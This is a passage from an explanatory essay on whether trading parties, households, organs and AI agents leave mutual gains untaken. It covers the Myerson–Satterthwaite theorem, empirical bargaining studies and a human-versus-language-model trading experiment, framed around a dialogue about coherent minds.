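| Procedure | When they trade | Average gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised broker | b is more than s | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best without a subsidy | b exceeds s by at least ¼ | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 50 cents | s is below ½ and b is above it | 1/8 | 75% |

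Under the best procedure, Alice and Bob miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades. They lose only 16 per cent of the value because the trades they miss are the least valuable.

Other distributions of valuations can be worse. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, prove that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gain, and that no higher share is guaranteed. Earlier work had only placed the guaranteed share between about 32 and 74 per cent. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, so a large market should lose a much smaller share of the possible gain to private information than a pair does.

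### Whether a hidden gain counts

When Alice asks for 58 cents and Bob offers 55, a sale at 60 cents would have left both better off, but neither of them knows this. If Alice lowered her price, she would save a few deals but earn less on all the deals she would have made anyway. So the pair do not knowingly refuse a gain. In Soares's examples, by contrast, everyone knows what both trades are worth to everyone else. The theorem is therefore consistent with his claim that capable traders take the certain gains they can see. But it also shows that traders cannot find the other gains through intelligence alone, because the theorem already assumes that both people bargain perfectly.

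Alice and Bob can do better if they make an agreement before they learn their own valuations. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found procedures that capture every gain without a subsidy, but in which some people expect to lose once they know what they want. In one such procedure, the mushroom goes to whoever reports the higher valuation, and Bob pays Alice

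¼ + (b² − s²)/2

dollars whether or not he gets it. (If this is negative, Alice pays Bob.) Each does best by being honest if the other is. Before they know their valuations, each expects to gain about 8.3 cents, compared with 7 cents from writing down prices, so both would sign.

But if Bob then finds that the mushroom is worth less than about 41 cents to him, he expects to lose money and would like to withdraw. David had the same difficulty with his promise about the anchovy pizza. A group can capture its hidden gains if its members have to keep to a prior contract. The theorem applies only to groups whose members can still withdraw once they know what they want.

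The commenter who raised the theorem against Wentworth and Lorell considered another solution, in which smart contracts reveal private information only under agreed conditions. If Alice and Bob could each verify the other's valuation, neither could hide their own. The commenter thought such contracts would probably be expensive to make, and so not always worthwhile.

### Trading again and again

People who meet repeatedly can learn information that others would not tell them. Golosov, Lorenzoni and Tsyvinski studied trade in two assets in *Decentralized Trading with Private Information* (2014), where only some traders know which asset is likelier to pay out. The traders meet in random pairs, and one member of each pair makes an offer that the other can only accept or reject. An uninformed trader can make small offers, losing little, and learn from the responses. This is worthwhile as long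 as significant gains remain, so the traders' holdings gradually approach an efficient allocation.

That result concerns the long run, but trading in the model stops at a random time, and some gains will usually remain after any limited number of rounds. If there is always a 9 in 10 chance of another round, the traders get only nine rounds on average. The proof covers only equilibria with two special properties, and Golosov and colleagues have no general proof that such equilibria exist.

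They contrast their model with an earlier one by Asher Wolinsky, in which traders exchange an indivisible good at given prices and some mutually beneficial trades never happen. Small test offers require a divisible good, unlike a used car, and a price that people can choose.

### Used cars and online haggling

Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, examined about 265,000 negotiations between professionals in the American wholesale used-car trade. An auction house first auctions each car with a secret reserve price. If the highest bid is below the reserve, which happens more than two-thirds of the time, the seller and the highest bidder exchange offers until they agree or give up.

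Larsen could not observe anyone's valuation directly. He estimated the buyers' valuations from the auctions. For the sellers, he used their responses to the auction price, assuming only that they behaved sensibly, for example by not accepting less than the car was worth to them. This gives ranges instead of exact figures:

| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by fleet and leasing companies |
|---|---|---|
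| Negotiations that fail although the buyer values the car more | 17.2–22.5% | 19.9–23.5% |
| Share of the possible gains lost | 17–23% | 12–20% |
| Shortfall from the best feasible procedure | $377–1,123 | $223–834 |

More than half of the failed negotiations were therefore missed gains. The share of value lost is close to the 16 per cent in the mushroom example, but the cause is different. Larsen estimates that private information alone would cause a loss of only about $9 to $59, so a better procedure could recover nearly all of the lost value. He suggests that the traders may have settled into a bad equilibrium, that exchanging offers may be a poor way to bargain, or that the theoretically best procedure may be too complicated to use or require knowledge that nobody has.

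Evidence from a related market suggests that how people bargain affects whether they reach a deal. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied tens of thousands of used-car negotiations that a company mediated by telephone. The company's most effective mediators were about 22 per cent more likely to close a deal than its least effective ones. They helped people agree faster rather than pushing those who disagreed to keep negotiating.

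Consumers may do worse than professionals. Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, used similar methods on data from eBay. For the median product, 37 per cent of negotiations ended without a deal even when the buyer valued the item more than the seller did. (The comparison of valuations is essential, because a failed negotiation is not always a missed gain. The typical bargaining session that Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) studied on eBay's German site succeeded 44 per cent of the time, but in some of the others the seller presumably valued the item more.)

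These results show that the ability to make side payments is not enough to ensure that traders capture every available gain. Car dealers have money and can agree on any price, yet they still miss gains. This counts against one commenter's argument on the dialogue that real markets mostly solve the problem, because money lets traders compensate one another and every business is already a kind of side deal.

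The results fit the claim about money pumps less well, because a middleman like the one who resold Alice's mushroom to Bob could profit from these missed sales.

### Plots of land within a family

Family members know one another better than car dealers know their customers, and they deal with one another for years. If private information were the main obstacle to shared gains, households should miss fewer of them.

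Udry (1996), in *Gender, Agricultural Production, and the Theory of the Household*, tested whether households leave gains untaken, using data on farms in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives often control separate plots. A household that wasted nothing would farm similar plots with equal intensity, whoever controlled them. Udry compared plots in the same household with the same crop in the same year, and found that the women's plots received much less labour and fertiliser than the men's. He estimated that households lost about 6 per cent of their output as a result.

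An example shows how they could avoid such a loss. Suppose the number of sacks of grain a plot yields is the square root of the hours spent on it. Bob's plot gets 80 hours and Alice's gets 20, so they harvest 8.9 and 4.5 sacks. If they moved 30 hours from Bob's plot to Alice's, each plot would yield 7.1 sacks and the total would rise by about 5 per cent. Alice could then give Bob a side payment of 2.2 sacks for the labour, and both would have more grain than before.

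Kazianga and Wahhaj (2015) later applied Udry's approach to newer data from Burkina Faso and rejected efficiency for both extended and nuclear families. In nuclear families, however, yields on individual plots were close to those on collective plots. Nikiema and Bitibale (2024), in *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice*, consider it unresolved whether observed or unobserved factors explain the difference between men's and women's productivity. If women's plots are worse in ways that researchers cannot measure, part of the apparent loss is not a missed gain. Studies of households in other countries, including Canada, France and Indonesia, have found more support for efficiency.

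These studies of cars, online sales and farms show that real groups miss gains, but none of them also measured how easily outsiders could use the same people as a money pump. They therefore do not show that groups are better at avoiding pumps than at taking gains.

### People, language models and a program written for the game

Soares predicts that AI systems powerful enough to end the period in which AI threatens a catastrophe will not pass up free valuables. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested much weaker systems, but under conditions that allow a direct comparison with people.

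The researchers recruited 216 people to play a trading game in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1 per chip. The players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, with nine offers in total. People played for real money, and the researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program written for this game that uses each acceptance or refusal to rule out some of the values other players might have, then makes the offer with the highest expected payoff for itself.

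The researchers calculated the largest total gain that would leave no player worse off, and measured how much of it each group achieved:

| Colours in the game | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| 3 | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| 4 | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |

The differences between GPT-4o and people were not statistically significant. Prompting the models to compare several possible offers before choosing one made little difference.

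The groups also failed in different ways. Bayesian agents asked for a lot and were often refused. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, and many of them mentioned fairness afterwards. The language models often gave away more chips than they asked for. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost an average of about 30 cents on each offer that was accepted, so it failed to avoid losses as well as to take gains.

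The percentages overstate how much gain the players knowingly refused. The researchers calculated the maximum using everyone's private values, which the players did not know, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem suggests that no procedure could reliably reach it. The players also had few turns and could not talk, sign contracts or read one another's code, so the experiment excluded most of the remedies that Soares relies on.

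GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and are far behind current models, so their results are weak evidence about what capable AI systems will do. The Bayesian agents are slightly more informative. They pursued only their own payoffs, but they calculated better than the other players and captured more of the total gain. This is consistent with the direction of Soares's claim, although Qian and colleagues note that the game suited those agents unusually well. A closer test would be to offer agents J's two trades, with all the values known and a way to pay one another, and check whether more capable models take the gain more often.

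### Organs and bacteria

J says no argument will persuade the pancreas and the thalamus (a relay centre in the brain) to make side deals in ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. He also mentions "the energy market (of sorts) inside a bacterium". Neither speaker cites any biology for either example.

The examples are hard to test because it is unclear what would count as a gain for an organ. Udry could measure a household's loss in crops, and Larsen the traders' loss in dollars. To show that a body passes up a certain gain, a biologist would have to find a different allocation of energy that makes one organ work better and none work worse. Pointing out that organs do not negotiate is not enough, since evolution may already have produced a good allocation, much as Wentworth and Lorell's designer sets a system's preferences in advance. Cells also make most of their own ATP from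 nutrients in the blood, so any competition between organs would be over those nutrients.

One reader of the dialogue thought markets were more relevant to powerful AI than bacteria were. The reader could probably run a bacterium's energy supply at least as well as the bacterium does, given the same information, but could not outperform a successful hedge fund trader.

### Weak parts of a growing mind

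In his comment on the dialogue, Wentworth doubted that N's argument describes how a mind becomes intelligent. A mind might begin as a market of weak subagents and grow more capable as a whole, while its parts remain too simple to make the deals N describes. He did not think it obvious that such a mind would choose to change itself so that its parts could make those deals.

The commenter who doubted that distant parts of a mind would understand one another also thought that payments between them would be hard to arrange, because every intermediary must find the exchange worthwhile. The commenter compared this to a medieval French villager trying to send $10 to a villager in China. If a payment passed through ten intermediaries and each kept a tenth of what it received, only about 35 per cent would arrive. The commenter thought a mind could manage one very important deal this way, but not every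 deal that might be worth making.

Distance can also prevent capable parts of a system from making deals with each other. Another commenter asked whether a system that never turns down free money must be small enough for its parts to communicate before an offer expires. Light takes about 19 milliseconds to travel from London to New York, so traders in the two cities cannot consult each other about an offer that lasts 10 milliseconds, though they could agree in advance on how to respond.

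Training or evolution could still bring about these deals between a mind's parts. If a mind loses enough by missing gains, either process may favour versions of it that miss fewer. But that pressure is weak when the losses are small, and a middleman can profit from the missed gains only if he can trade with the parts separately.

Wentworth also doubts whether he would want this to happen to him. He thinks human values may resemble a market of weak subagents, but he is not convinced that making the subagents better at trading is the right way to develop his own values. Suppose Carol is torn between her ambition and her love of company. If both parts became expert negotiators, they could divide her weekends efficiently, but the division would depend partly on which bargained harder. She might prefer to find out gradually how much each matters to her. N could reply that both parts would do better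 by their own standards, but Carol may not want to settle her values by what those parts want now.
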